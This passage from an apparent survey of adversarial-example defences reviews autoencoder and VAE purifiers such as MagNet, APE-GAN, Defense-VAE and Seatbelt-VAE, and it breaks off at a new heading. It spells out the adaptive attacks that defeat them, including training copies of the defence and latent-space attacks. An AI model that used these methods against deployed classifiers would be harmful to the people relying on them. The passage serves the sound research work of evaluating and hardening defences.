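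## MagNet: detecting and repairing inputs with hidden autoencoders

The denoising autoencoder of 2014 failed once an attacker could compute gradients through it. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) expected the same of any autoencoder whose parameters the attacker knows, so they tried to keep the parameters secret. Their MagNet system rejects images that its autoencoders reconstruct badly, repairs the others, and can pick its autoencoder at random from a collection. It stopped most attacks that didn't take it into account. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, beat it almost every time without knowing its parameters, by training their own autoencoders.

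### Rejecting some images and repairing the rest

Meng and Chen give two reasons why classifiers misclassify adversarial examples. Some examples lie far from the data manifold, and the classifier must still assign them a class because it can't reject them. Others lie close to the manifold, but where the classifier generalises poorly. MagNet uses detectors to reject the distant examples and a "reformer" to move the nearby ones back towards the manifold. Its name comes from the way a magnet attracts nearby iron particles but can't move distant ones.

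The simplest detector measures the reconstruction error,

$$E(x)=\lVert x-R(x)\rVert_p ,$$

and rejects the image if the error is above a threshold. With $p=1$ the error is the sum of all the pixel differences, while $p=2$ gives more weight to large differences in single pixels. On MNIST, Meng and Chen use one detector of each type.

MagNet sets the threshold using 5,000 normal images kept out of training. Each MNIST detector may reject at most 0.1% of these, or five images, so the threshold can be as low as the sixth-largest reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 0.5%, or 25 images. A lower threshold would catch smaller perturbations but also reject more normal images.

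Neither the threshold nor the training requires adversarial examples. Meng and Chen saw this as an advantage over an earlier detector from Metzen and colleagues, which was trained on adversarial examples and worked poorly when the perturbations were larger or smaller than those in training. But it also means that adversarial examples are not guaranteed to exceed the threshold.

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) had already used reconstruction error to detect attacks. Its decoder redraws an MNIST digit from the classifier's ten logits, and a large difference between the drawing and the input suggests an attack. A randomly chosen adversarial image has a larger difference than a randomly chosen clean one 96.2% of the time. This probability is called the area under the curve (AUC), and guessing would give 50%.

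If no MagNet detector rejects the image, the reformer passes it through an autoencoder and the classifier labels the reconstruction. The classifier does not change, so a defender can add MagNet to an existing system.

MagNet's autoencoders are very small. The one for CIFAR-10 has three convolutional layers at full resolution and no narrow middle layer, so it is an autoencoder only in a loose sense. Meng and Chen trained it to remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, and it is closer to a learned noise filter than to a model of what cats and lorries look like. Each output pixel depends only on a 7 by 7 patch of input pixels, so the network cannot detect whether the picture as a whole is natural.

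### Comparing the classifier's answers before and after reconstruction

Reconstruction error misses adversarial examples that the autoencoder reproduces well. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen therefore added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for the input, $P$, with its probabilities for the reconstruction, $Q$. Reconstruction should hardly change these probabilities for a normal image, but it may disturb an adversarial perturbation enough to change them noticeably, even when the pixels change little.

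The detector measures the gap by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Each sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one distribution from the average of the two. The result is 0 if $P$ and $Q$ are equal and $\log 2\approx 0.69$ if no class has positive probability under both.

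Meng and Chen ran into a numerical problem with this measure. When one logit is far ahead of the rest, the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives that class a probability very close to 1. If the same class is also far ahead after reconstruction, the divergence is almost zero, even if its lead has shrunk a great deal. They solved this by dividing the logits $l_i$ by a temperature $T$ greater than 1:

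$$P_i=\frac{\exp(l_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j/T)} .$$

This keeps the classes in the same order but brings their probabilities closer together.

Suppose there are three classes, and an attacked image has logits $(30, 10, 0)$ before reconstruction and $(20, 14, 0)$ after it. The wrong class still leads, so the reformer won't correct the mistake, but its lead has fallen from 20 to 6. At $T=10$ the logits become $(3,1,0)$ and $(2,1.4,0)$, which gives

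$$P=(0.844,\,0.114,\,0.042),\quad Q=(0.594,\,0.326,\,0.080),\quad M=(0.719,\,0.220,\,0.061).$$

The two sums are 0.045 and 0.036, and half their total gives a divergence of 0.041. At $T=1$, the wrong class has a probability above 99.7% both times, and the divergence is only 0.0009.

A small number matters because normal images do not always have smaller ones. For example, a normal image that is hard to classify might have logits $(6,5,0)$ before reconstruction and $(5.6,5.2,0)$ after.

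| Image | Divergence at $T=1$ | Divergence at $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.0009 | 0.041 |
| Normal but hard to classify | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

At $T=1$, any threshold low enough to catch the attacked image also rejects the normal one. The temperature reverses their order.

For CIFAR-10, MagNet uses two of these detectors, at $T=10$ and $T=40$, each set to reject at most 1% of normal images. Meng and Chen found that the lower temperature worked better on adversarial examples that fool the classifier by a narrow margin, and the higher temperature worked better on those that fool it by a wide margin.

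### Results against attackers who ignore MagNet

MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen then ran ten attacks per dataset on the classifier alone and passed the resulting adversarial examples to the defended system. These attacks are oblivious, although Meng and Chen call them black-box. The table gives the strongest four. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary, and the L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack changes as few pixels as possible.

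| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

On MNIST, accuracy with MagNet was above 99% for nine of the ten attacks, but several of these attacks were weak. The L-infinity budgets for FGSM and its iterative version were 0.005 and 0.01, far below the usual 0.3, and even the undefended classifier kept 96.8% accuracy against FGSM at 0.005.

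"Accuracy" also has an unusual meaning here. MagNet is counted as correct on an adversarial example if it either classifies the image correctly or rejects it. It can therefore score 100% on CIFAR-10 images attacked by FGSM at a budget of 0.05, because the perturbation is large enough to detect, even though it scores only 86.8% on clean images. This definition is reasonable for a system that can reject inputs, but the figures are not comparable with the robust accuracy of a classifier that must always choose a class.

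MagNet often stopped larger perturbations more easily than smaller ones. When Meng and Chen doubled the budget of an iterative L2 attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.25 to 0.5, MagNet's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 83.3%. The attacks used the larger budget because they didn't account for MagNet's detectors. An attacker who did account for them could have kept the perturbations small, so a larger budget doesn't put an attacker at a disadvantage.

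Meng and Chen found that the two parts of MagNet complement each other when they varied the confidence $\kappa$ of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the margin by which the wrong class must lead. At low confidence, the perturbations are small and the reformer usually repairs them. At high confidence, the reformer fails but the detectors flag the inputs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dipped at intermediate confidence, though it stayed above 80%, because the reformer had begun to fail and the detectors did not yet respond reliably. Meng and Chen called this dip a window of opportunity for the attacker.

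### Picking an autoencoder at random

When the attacker had full knowledge of the reformer, the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Meng and Chen had expected this, because the autoencoder and the classifier together form a new classifier, which must have adversarial examples of its own unless it is perfect. They wrote in their conference slides, *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* (2017), that "Whitebox defense is not practical".

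MagNet uses an idea from cryptography. A good cipher is secure even if everyone knows how it works, because the attacker doesn't know the key and can't try every possible one. Similarly, MagNet could keep many autoencoders and choose one at random for each session or even each image. Against a grey-box attacker, this works only if adversarial examples made for one autoencoder fail on the others.

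To make the autoencoders different, Meng and Chen trained eight of them together with the loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\big(x,R_i(x)\big)-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{MSE}\Big(R_i(x),\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_j(x)\Big),$$

where $R_i$ is the $i$th autoencoder and MSE is the mean squared difference between two images. The left-hand sum asks for accurate reconstructions. The other penalises resemblance, since the loss falls as each reconstruction moves away from the average of all eight. They chose $\alpha=0.2$.

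This penalty is fairly mild. Write $e_i=R_i(x)-x$ for the error of each autoencoder and $\bar e$ for the average error. Up to a constant factor, the loss is then

$$n\lVert\bar e\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\sum_i\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2 .$$

Errors that all the autoencoders share count in full, and errors particular to one of them count 80%. The loss is still lowest when all eight autoencoders reconstruct the input perfectly and therefore give identical outputs. The loss also measures differences between reconstructions of training images, and these differences need not make the autoencoders vulnerable to different attacks. Meng and Chen do not compare these autoencoders with ones trained without the penalty, so its contribution is unclear.

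In the test, the attacker targeted one of the eight autoencoders and MagNet used one of the eight. Accuracy was essentially 0% when the two matched and between 90% and 94% when they differed. When MagNet chose at random, accuracy was between 80.3% and 81.7%, as expected if the attacker guesses right one time in eight (seven eighths of 92.5% is about 81%). The grey-box figure of about 80% therefore applies only to an attacker who prepares for a single autoencoder.

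The test favoured MagNet in another way. The attack could handle only one combined network, so Meng and Chen removed the detectors. They also set the confidence to 0, because high-confidence examples would have been unfair without the detectors. As in the attack by Hlihor and colleagues, this leaves images so close to the decision boundary that a small difference between autoencoders can restore the correct class.

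### Training 32 copies

Carlini and Wagner attacked all of MagNet at once. They trained 32 autoencoders for use as reformers and detectors, separate from the 16 that the defender would use, and looked for a single image that fooled all their own. For a target class $t$, the attack minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+c\sum_j\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i\big(R_j(x')\big)-Z_t\big(R_j(x')\big),\,-\kappa\Big)+d\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

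The sum weighted by $c$ applies the usual Carlini–Wagner loss to the classifier's output on each reformer's reconstruction, which pushes the target class towards the highest score on all of them. The sum weighted by $d$ covers the detectors, where $D_j(x')$ is the score that detector $j$ gives the image and $\tau_j$ is its threshold. A detector adds to the loss only while its score is above its threshold. A binary search sets $c$ and $d$ together.

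Carlini and Wagner allowed for differences between their copies and the real system. They set their thresholds to reject 1% of normal images, compared with 0.1% for Meng and Chen's MNIST detectors, so an image that passed the copies would probably pass the originals. They also required the target class to lead by $\kappa=1$. They ran the attack for 10,000 steps and did not tune any of these settings.

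| Dataset | System | Attack success | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No defence | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | No defence | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

The attacker had to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. This is some gain, but the CIFAR-10 changes, at 0.45, are still within the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The attack also had to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than the task in Meng and Chen's attacks, where any wrong class would do.

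The result undermines the analogy with cryptography, where knowing one key of a good cipher reveals nothing about the others. Autoencoders trained on the same images for the same task have much in common, and an image that fools 32 of them at once probably exploits what they share. A larger collection of similar autoencoders would therefore add little security. More varied autoencoders might add more, but Meng and Chen's eight had the same architecture.

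One caveat is that Carlini and Wagner attacked a MagNet they had trained themselves. The published code did not include the CIFAR-10 version, so they rebuilt it from the description. Still, Meng and Chen had already found that the reformer's accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker knew it, so the main dispute is whether attacks transfer between autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone claiming grey-box security generate attacks on a copy of the complete defence, because attacks generated on an undefended classifier are a poor test of the defence.

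### APE-GAN and repairs that make things worse

Carlini and Wagner also tested *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017), a similar defence that learns from adversarial examples. Its purifier is the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Here the generator receives an image attacked by FGSM and is trained to return the clean original. Its loss weights squared pixel error at 0.7 and fooling the discriminator at 0.3, which should keep the output looking like a natural image.

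Against the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack, APE-GAN cut the error rate from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and to 30.5% on CIFAR-10, with little increase in error on clean images. It did less well against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, such as the L0 Carlini–Wagner attack, which still caused an error rate of 27.0% on MNIST. Shen and colleagues made all the attacks on the classifier alone, so these too were oblivious, although they describe the setting as white-box because the attacker has complete access to the classifier.

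Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack only by replacing the logits $Z(x')$ with $Z(G(x'))$, where $G$ is the generator. The adapted attack succeeded on every image. The mean distortion rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

They also measured how far these images were from the originals before and after the generator "repaired" them. The average distance rose from 4.3 to 5.8, so the attack had found changes that the generator amplified. They don't say which dataset this was, and the distances are larger than the distortions above, so the ratio is more informative than the distances themselves. In the pictures, faint lines in the attacked image became more pronounced after the repair. The overcorrecting projection in the two-dimensional example also amplifies the attack's changes.

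### An attack that succeeds without knowing about MagNet

MagNet's worst result on MNIST was against the attack that changed the fewest pixels. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, found that a related attack could beat it even when the attacker had never heard of it. The elastic-net attack, or EAD, adds an L1 term to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

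$$c\,f(x')+\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+\beta\lVert x'-x\rVert_1 ,$$

where $f$ is the loss that rewards a wrong class. The L1 distance is the sum of all the pixel changes. After each gradient step, the attack resets every pixel that has moved by $\beta$ or less and pulls the others back by $\beta$. The perturbation ends up in a few important pixels instead of spreading thinly over the image.

Lu and colleagues made these examples on the undefended classifier at several confidence levels. At the most effective level, the ordinary L2 attack got past MagNet on 10% of MNIST images and 52% of CIFAR-10 images, while EAD succeeded on 90.2% and 79.8%, respectively. They then tried to strengthen MagNet, partly on Meng's advice, by adding divergence detectors on MNIST and increasing the filters in each autoencoder layer from 3 to 256.

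| Version of MagNet | Best EAD success, MNIST | Best EAD success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| Divergence detectors added | 55.6% | (already in the default) |
| 256 filters | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Both changes | 66.3% | not tested |

The divergence detectors helped most, though they lowered clean accuracy on MNIST from 99.1% to 97.8%. Wider autoencoders stopped more of the L2 attacks but fewer of the strongest EAD attacks, possibly because a better autoencoder also reproduces the altered pixels more faithfully. Lu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

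The size of the effect is uncertain. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce Meng and Chen's best results. The L2 attack beat their version of MagNet on 52% of CIFAR-10 images, whereas the original had stopped it on more than 80% at every confidence level. Most of their EAD rows for MNIST also list an L1 distance smaller than the L2 distance, which is impossible if both measure the same perturbation. EAD may therefore succeed partly because it makes larger changes. But that can't be the whole explanation, because raising the confidence of the L2 attack also makes its changes larger, and its success rate on MNIST never exceeded 10%.

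### Training the autoencoder on the classifier's answers

Comparing outputs has lasted longer than the rest of MagNet. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue that MagNet trains its autoencoders for the wrong task. An accurate copy of an attacked image may also copy the perturbation. They drop the pixel error and train the autoencoder to minimise

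$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x)\,\Vert\,F(R(x))\big),$$

where $F$ gives the classifier's probabilities. The reconstruction only has to get the same answer from the classifier as the input does, and to a person it can look like noise. The same divergence is the detection score at test time. If it exceeds a threshold, the system uses the classifier's answer for the reconstruction, and otherwise its answer for the original image.

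On CIFAR-10, with attacks made on the classifier alone, this system kept 80.5% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 16.5% for an autoencoder trained on pixel error. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. The pixel-trained autoencoder had to compress 3,072 values into 40, and it scored between 16.2% and 16.6% whatever the attack, which suggests that its reconstructions were too blurred for the classifier.

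When the attacker could compute gradients through the autoencoder, accuracy on the reconstructions fell to almost 0%. The detection score still partly separated attacked images from clean ones, with an AUC of 0.77 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.73 for an L1 attack. But these attacks targeted only the classifier's label for the reconstruction, and the classifier still labelled more than 90% of the attacked images correctly when given them directly. To beat the whole system, an attacker would want the same wrong label for both the image and its reconstruction, which would keep the detection score low. An attacker could pursue that goal with Carlini and Wagner's joint loss, but Vacanti and Van Looveren did not test such an attack.

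They did find that the attacks transferred poorly. Replacing the autoencoder with a version saved earlier in its training brought accuracy back to 67.6% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, and they suggest combining several such versions. This is similar to MagNet's random choice of autoencoder, and an attacker could respond in the same way, by training against many versions at once.

Other detectors use both of MagNet's signals, the reconstruction error and the distance between the classifier's two outputs. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) treats them as a pair and rejects images whose pair is an outlier. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses MagNet as a baseline, with a threshold that allows it to reject 15% of clean images, far more than the 0.1% to 1% that Meng and Chen allowed.

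In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of published defences and asked them to write attacks. Five of the six agents produced a working attack on a re-implementation of MagNet, reducing its accuracy from 71.1% to between 0.1% and 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have used simplified versions of the defences or poor settings, so a successful attack in the benchmark does not definitively break the original defence.

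## Variational autoencoders as purifiers, and attacks on their latent space

MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder worked on small patches and could not check whether the whole image looked natural. A variational autoencoder (VAE) seems better suited because it describes the whole image with one short latent vector and has a prior that gives unusual vectors a low probability. VAE purifiers restored most of the lost accuracy on simple datasets when the attacker targeted only the classifier. But a VAE is itself a neural network, and an attacker can change an image slightly so that the VAE reconstructs a different image. Researchers have proposed several remedies, but how effective they appear depends heavily on how well the attack used to test them accounts for them.

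### One reconstruction for each class

*PuVAE* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses a conditional VAE, which takes a class label $k$ as an extra input. The ELBO for such a model is the usual one with the label added:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_k(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x,k)}\log p(x\mid z,k)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,k)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

At test time the true class is unknown. PuVAE therefore makes one reconstruction $R_k(x)$ for every class and keeps the one closest to the input:

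$$\hat x=R_{k^*}(x),\qquad k^*=\arg\min_k \lVert x-R_k(x)\rVert .$$

The classifier then labels $\hat x$. Hwang and colleagues report accuracy competitive with the best defences of the time, without prior knowledge of the attack. PuVAE was about 130 times faster than Defense-GAN, a purifier that searches a generator's latent space for the image closest to the input. In their pictures of digits attacked by FGSM at a budget of 0.3, purification removes the noise and preserves the digits' shape, including the slant of a handwritten 1.

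If each $R_k$ draws a convincing member of class $k$, the choice of $k^*$ almost settles the answer, and the classifier only confirms it. An attacker who knows this can try to bring the reconstruction for a wrong class $t$ closer than the one for the true class $y$ by minimising

$$\lVert x'-R_t(x')\rVert^2-\lVert x'-R_y(x')\rVert^2 .$$

This loss has ordinary gradients, so the attacker need not differentiate through the choice of the minimum.

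Suppose the attack did not change the reconstructions. If the correct one is at a distance of 2 from the input, the wrong one at 6, and the two are 6 apart, the attacker would have to move the input by $(6^2-2^2)/(2\cdot 6)\approx 2.7$ to make the wrong one closer. That is more than the 1.64 that Carlini and Wagner needed on average against an undefended MNIST classifier. But the reconstructions do change, because the encoder's input is the attacked image. PuVAE's security therefore depends on how much a small change to the image can move the latent code, and restoring FGSM images doesn't measure that.

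### Learning the repair from attacked images

In *Defense-VAE*, Li and Ji (2018) train the VAE on pairs of images. The encoder receives an attacked image $\hat x=x+\delta$, and the decoder has to produce the clean image $x$:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\hat x)}\log p(x\mid z)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\hat x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

This discourages the VAE from copying the perturbation. Li and Ji made 12 attacked versions of every training image, using four settings each of FGSM, a randomised form of FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack. In a variant of the method, they added the classifier's cross-entropy, weighted by $\lambda$, to the loss and fine-tuned the VAE and the classifier together.

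The table averages their results over three or four classifiers and the three attacks. The CelebA task is to tell men from women in photographs of faces.

| Dataset | Clean images, classifier alone | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, Defense-VAE | Attacked, fine-tuned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% | 7.6% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.0% | 10.3% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 95.2% | 5.3% | 91.6% | 94.4% |
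| CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 5.4% | 44.3% | 50.4% |

Li and Ji call these attacks white-box, but they report no attack computed through the VAE, so the results apply to an oblivious attacker. Both kinds of FGSM used a perturbation budget of 0.3 even on CIFAR-10, almost ten times the usual 8/255. Noise this large is easy to see, and probably easier to remove than a small perturbation from an iterative attack.

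On Fashion-MNIST, the fine-tuned system did better on attacked images than the original classifier did on clean ones. The weakest of the four classifiers gained the most, from 71.6% on clean images to 77.9% on FGSM images, so the additional training probably explains much of the improvement. The system may also have learned from FGSM training examples to identify the class from the perturbation itself, because FGSM uses the true class to decide the direction of every pixel change.

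Other results also suggest that the VAE learned to undo particular attacks. When Li and Ji left the Carlini–Wagner attack out of the training set, average accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under that attack fell from 83.6% to 38.3%, even with classifiers retrained on the VAE's reconstructions. Adding DeepFool examples, which have a similar pattern, brought it back up to 81.7%.

Results from transferred attacks support the same conclusion. Li and Ji trained substitute classifiers on 150 images labelled by the real classifier, then made FGSM examples on the substitutes. The bare classifiers were 26.5% accurate on these examples, compared with 10.6% on FGSM examples made directly on the classifiers. With the VAE in front, accuracy was lower on the transferred examples (76.8%) than on the direct ones (82.2%). The VAE had trained on attacks against the real classifiers, and it repaired those stronger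 examples better than the weaker transferred ones, which were not part of its training.

Defense-VAE does have the advantage of speed, processing 1,000 images in 9 seconds. Defense-GAN took 442 seconds because it runs 200 gradient steps from each of ten starting points. The design of Defense-VAE is still in use. Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders*, put a similar VAE in front of a network that selects radio beams and report 85% accuracy under "semi-white" and black-box attacks.

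### Moving the latent code to another image

An attacker can also target the VAE directly, without reference to any classifier. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, describe the latent-space attack, which they considered the most effective one known against VAEs. The attacker chooses a target image $x^t$ and looks for a small change $d$ that makes the encoder treat the altered image like the target:

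$$\min_d\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x+d)\,\Vert\,q(z\mid x^t)\big)+\lambda\lVert d\rVert_2 .$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attack penalises changes to the image. If the two distributions match, the decoder outputs the target. In one example from Willetts and colleagues, an ordinary VAE reconstructed an altered photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman as a face much like that of the magazine editor Anna Wintour. A related attack works on the output and makes the target image as probable as possible under the decoder.

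When both encodings have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, the divergence is

$$\frac{\lVert\mu(x+d)-\mu(x^t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

so the attacker is shrinking the distance between the two codes, measured in units of the encoder's noise.

Willetts and colleagues trace the weakness to two kinds of sensitivity. A small change in the image can greatly change the code, and a small change in the code can greatly change the decoded image. If the encoder adds almost no noise, training does nothing to prevent either, and the network can behave like a lookup table in which neighbouring codes stand for unrelated images. Adding more noise discourages this during training, because the decoder has to reconstruct the same image from a whole neighbourhood of codes.

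The attack also avoids any extra penalty from the prior. The target is an ordinary image with an ordinary code, so an attacked image with a matching code has a divergence term in the ELBO no larger than the target's. The attack is still detectable from the reconstruction, which no longer resembles the input. But an attacker who only wants a wrong class may need to move the code only just across a class boundary, and the reconstruction might then stay close to the input.

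### Smoother codes in several layers

To make the latent space smoother, Willetts and colleagues penalise the total correlation, which measures how far the latent coordinates depend on one another. Let $q(z)$ be the average of the encoder's distributions over all training images. The objective becomes

$$\mathrm{ELBO}-(\beta-1)\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\Vert\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

where $q(z_j)$ is the distribution of coordinate $j$ alone. The penalty is zero if the coordinates are independent, and $\beta=1$ gives an ordinary VAE.

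The penalty comes from research on disentangled representations, where each coordinate is meant to control one feature of the image. It improves robustness by leading the encoder to use more noise, so the codes of different images overlap more. Willetts and colleagues say that disentanglement itself generally doesn't make their models robust. The simpler $\beta$-VAE multiplies the entire divergence term of the ELBO by $\beta$, but this harms the reconstructions more.

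A strong total-correlation penalty still blurs the images. Willetts and colleagues therefore added more layers of latent variables, $z^1,\dots,z^L$, with each layer's prior depending on the layer above. In the simplest version, the decoder takes only $z^1$ as input, and the penalty did not improve robustness as much, probably because an attacker has to control only that layer. In their final model, the Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder takes all the layers as input and the penalty applies to the top one. The attack on this model sums the divergences across all layers, which worked better than attacking the top or bottom layer alone.

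They ran 500 latent-space attacks on each model, covering ten pairs of images and 50 values of $\lambda$. For the Seatbelt-VAE on pictures of chairs and 3D faces, the divergence remaining after the attack grew by a factor of about ten million from the smallest to the largest value of $\beta$. The negative log-likelihood of the target image, which measures how badly the attack missed, only doubled. The likelihood is the better guide to the attack's success because the divergence depends on the encoder's noise, $\sigma$. Two codes that differ by 2 in one coordinate have a divergence of 2 when $\sigma=1$ and 20,000 when $\sigma=0.01$.

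Willetts and colleagues also trained classifiers on the latent codes and on the reconstructions, using convolutional networks for the reconstructions. The table gives their accuracy before and after the attack. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

| Classifier's input | Ordinary VAE | Total-correlation penalty | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, latent code | 72% → 15% | 69% → 46% | 78% → 57% |
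| SVHN, reconstruction | 67% → 13% | 64% → 36% | 67% → 41% |
| CIFAR-10, latent code | 57% → 16% | 49% → 26% | 48% → 39% |
| CIFAR-10, reconstruction | 44% → 7% | 42% → 32% | 41% → 34% |

The Seatbelt-VAE lost the least accuracy in every row, though its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was low to begin with. The attack included the VAE but not the classifier. It tried to match the whole code of an image from another class, which is more than an attacker needs to cause a wrong label. It also used $\lambda=1$ throughout instead of the most effective value for each model. An attack on the classifier's loss through the VAE might therefore do more damage.

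Willetts and colleagues observed that the optimiser hardly moved away from the original image when it attacked a Seatbelt-VAE, and took this as a sign of robustness. It could also mean that the search failed, since an optimiser with almost no gradient stays near its starting point too.

### Checking the encoder's code against the decoder

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, tested the total-correlation penalty on other datasets, using VAEs with a single latent layer, and found no consistent improvement over an ordinary VAE. Their defence leaves the trained VAE unchanged and corrects the latent code at test time.

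The encoder quickly approximates the true posterior, $p(z\mid x)\propto p(x\mid z)\,p(z)$, which depends only on the decoder and the prior. A code has a high posterior probability if it decodes to something like the input and isn't too unlikely under the prior. A small perturbation can make the encoder output the wrong code, but it barely changes how well a given code fits the pixels.

Suppose one code decodes to a cat at an L2 distance of 1 from the clean image, and another to a dog at a distance of 10. After an attack of L2 size 0.5, the cat is at most 1.5 from the attacked image and the dog is at least 9.5 away. With a Gaussian decoder of variance 1, the attacked image's log-likelihood is therefore at least $(9.5^2-1.5^2)/2=44$ higher under the cat's code than under the dog's. If the encoder returns the dog's code, the decoder's likelihoods are overwhelming evidence that the encoder is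 wrong.

To use this evidence, Kuzina and colleagues start from the encoder's code and run a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which takes random steps designed so that, in the long run, the codes it visits follow the true posterior. Their version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), treats the code as a ball rolling over a landscape with height

$$U(z)=-\log p(x^a\mid z)-\log p(z),$$

where $x^a$ is the attacked image. Each step gives the ball a random push, follows its path using the gradient of $U$, and accepts or rejects the endpoint by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulated path. Good explanations of the image lie in the valleys, where the ball spends most of its time.

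They bound the total variation distance (TV), a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the codes after $t$ steps and the encoder's codes for the clean image $x$:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(q^{(t)}(z\mid x^a),\,q(z\mid x)\big)\le \mathrm{TV}\big(q^{(t)}(z\mid x^a),\,p(z\mid x^a)\big)+\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\Vert p(z\mid x)\big)}+o\big(\sqrt{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert}\big).$$

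The leading term on the right shrinks as the chain runs longer. The square root measures the encoder's ordinary error on a clean image, and the last term becomes negligible when the perturbation $\varepsilon$ is very small. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a perturbation of a definite size. It also doesn't show that the chain converges quickly. The dog's code may lie in a separate region of high probability, which the chain could take a long time to leave.

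The tests used a linear classifier on the latent codes and PGD attacks on the encoder and classifier, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. ColorMNIST consists of MNIST digits in seven colours.

| Task | Clean, VAE | Clean, with HMC | Attacked, VAE | Attacked, with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 76% | 8% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78% | 56% | 0% | 14% |
| ColorMNIST, digit | 100% | 42% | 4% | 16% |
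| ColorMNIST, colour | 100% | 100% | 6% | 68% |

HMC raised accuracy under attack in every row, but accuracy stayed at 25% or below on every task except colour. HMC also greatly reduced accuracy on clean images, probably because the classifier was trained on the encoder's average codes and then given codes from the HMC chain, which follow a different distribution. Kuzina and colleagues write that performance on clean images does not decrease, which is true of the reconstruction error but not of accuracy on these classification tasks.

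The reconstructions recovered better than the labels. In separate attacks on the encoder alone, with a budget of 0.2 on MNIST, HMC raised the similarity between the reconstructions of clean and attacked images from 0.36 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. HMC also helped NVAE, a much deeper VAE with many latent layers, on MNIST and on photographs of faces.

Training the encoder to resist attacks may work better. Kuzina and colleagues quote a digit accuracy of 87% for one such method, Smooth Encoders, on ColorMNIST at a budget of 0.2, where HMC reached 11%. The comparison is unsettled because they suspect a mistake in the original evaluation, which had a reconstruction error more than six times that of their own.

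In all these tests, the attacker knew the encoder, and the classifier where there was one, but didn't account for HMC. Kuzina and colleagues also tested an attack on the encoder that did account for it, and found that an effective perturbation was much harder to construct. This is weak evidence for the defence, because an attacker who knows about HMC could always submit the image they would have made without that knowledge. If the informed attack does worse, its search for a perturbation has failed. HMC makes that search difficult because the pushes are random, the choice to accept or reject has no useful derivative, and the gradient has to pass back through a long chain of steps. These difficulties match the three kinds of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described. Kuzina and colleagues suggest trying more sophisticated adaptive attacks.

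### Restoring the lost gradients

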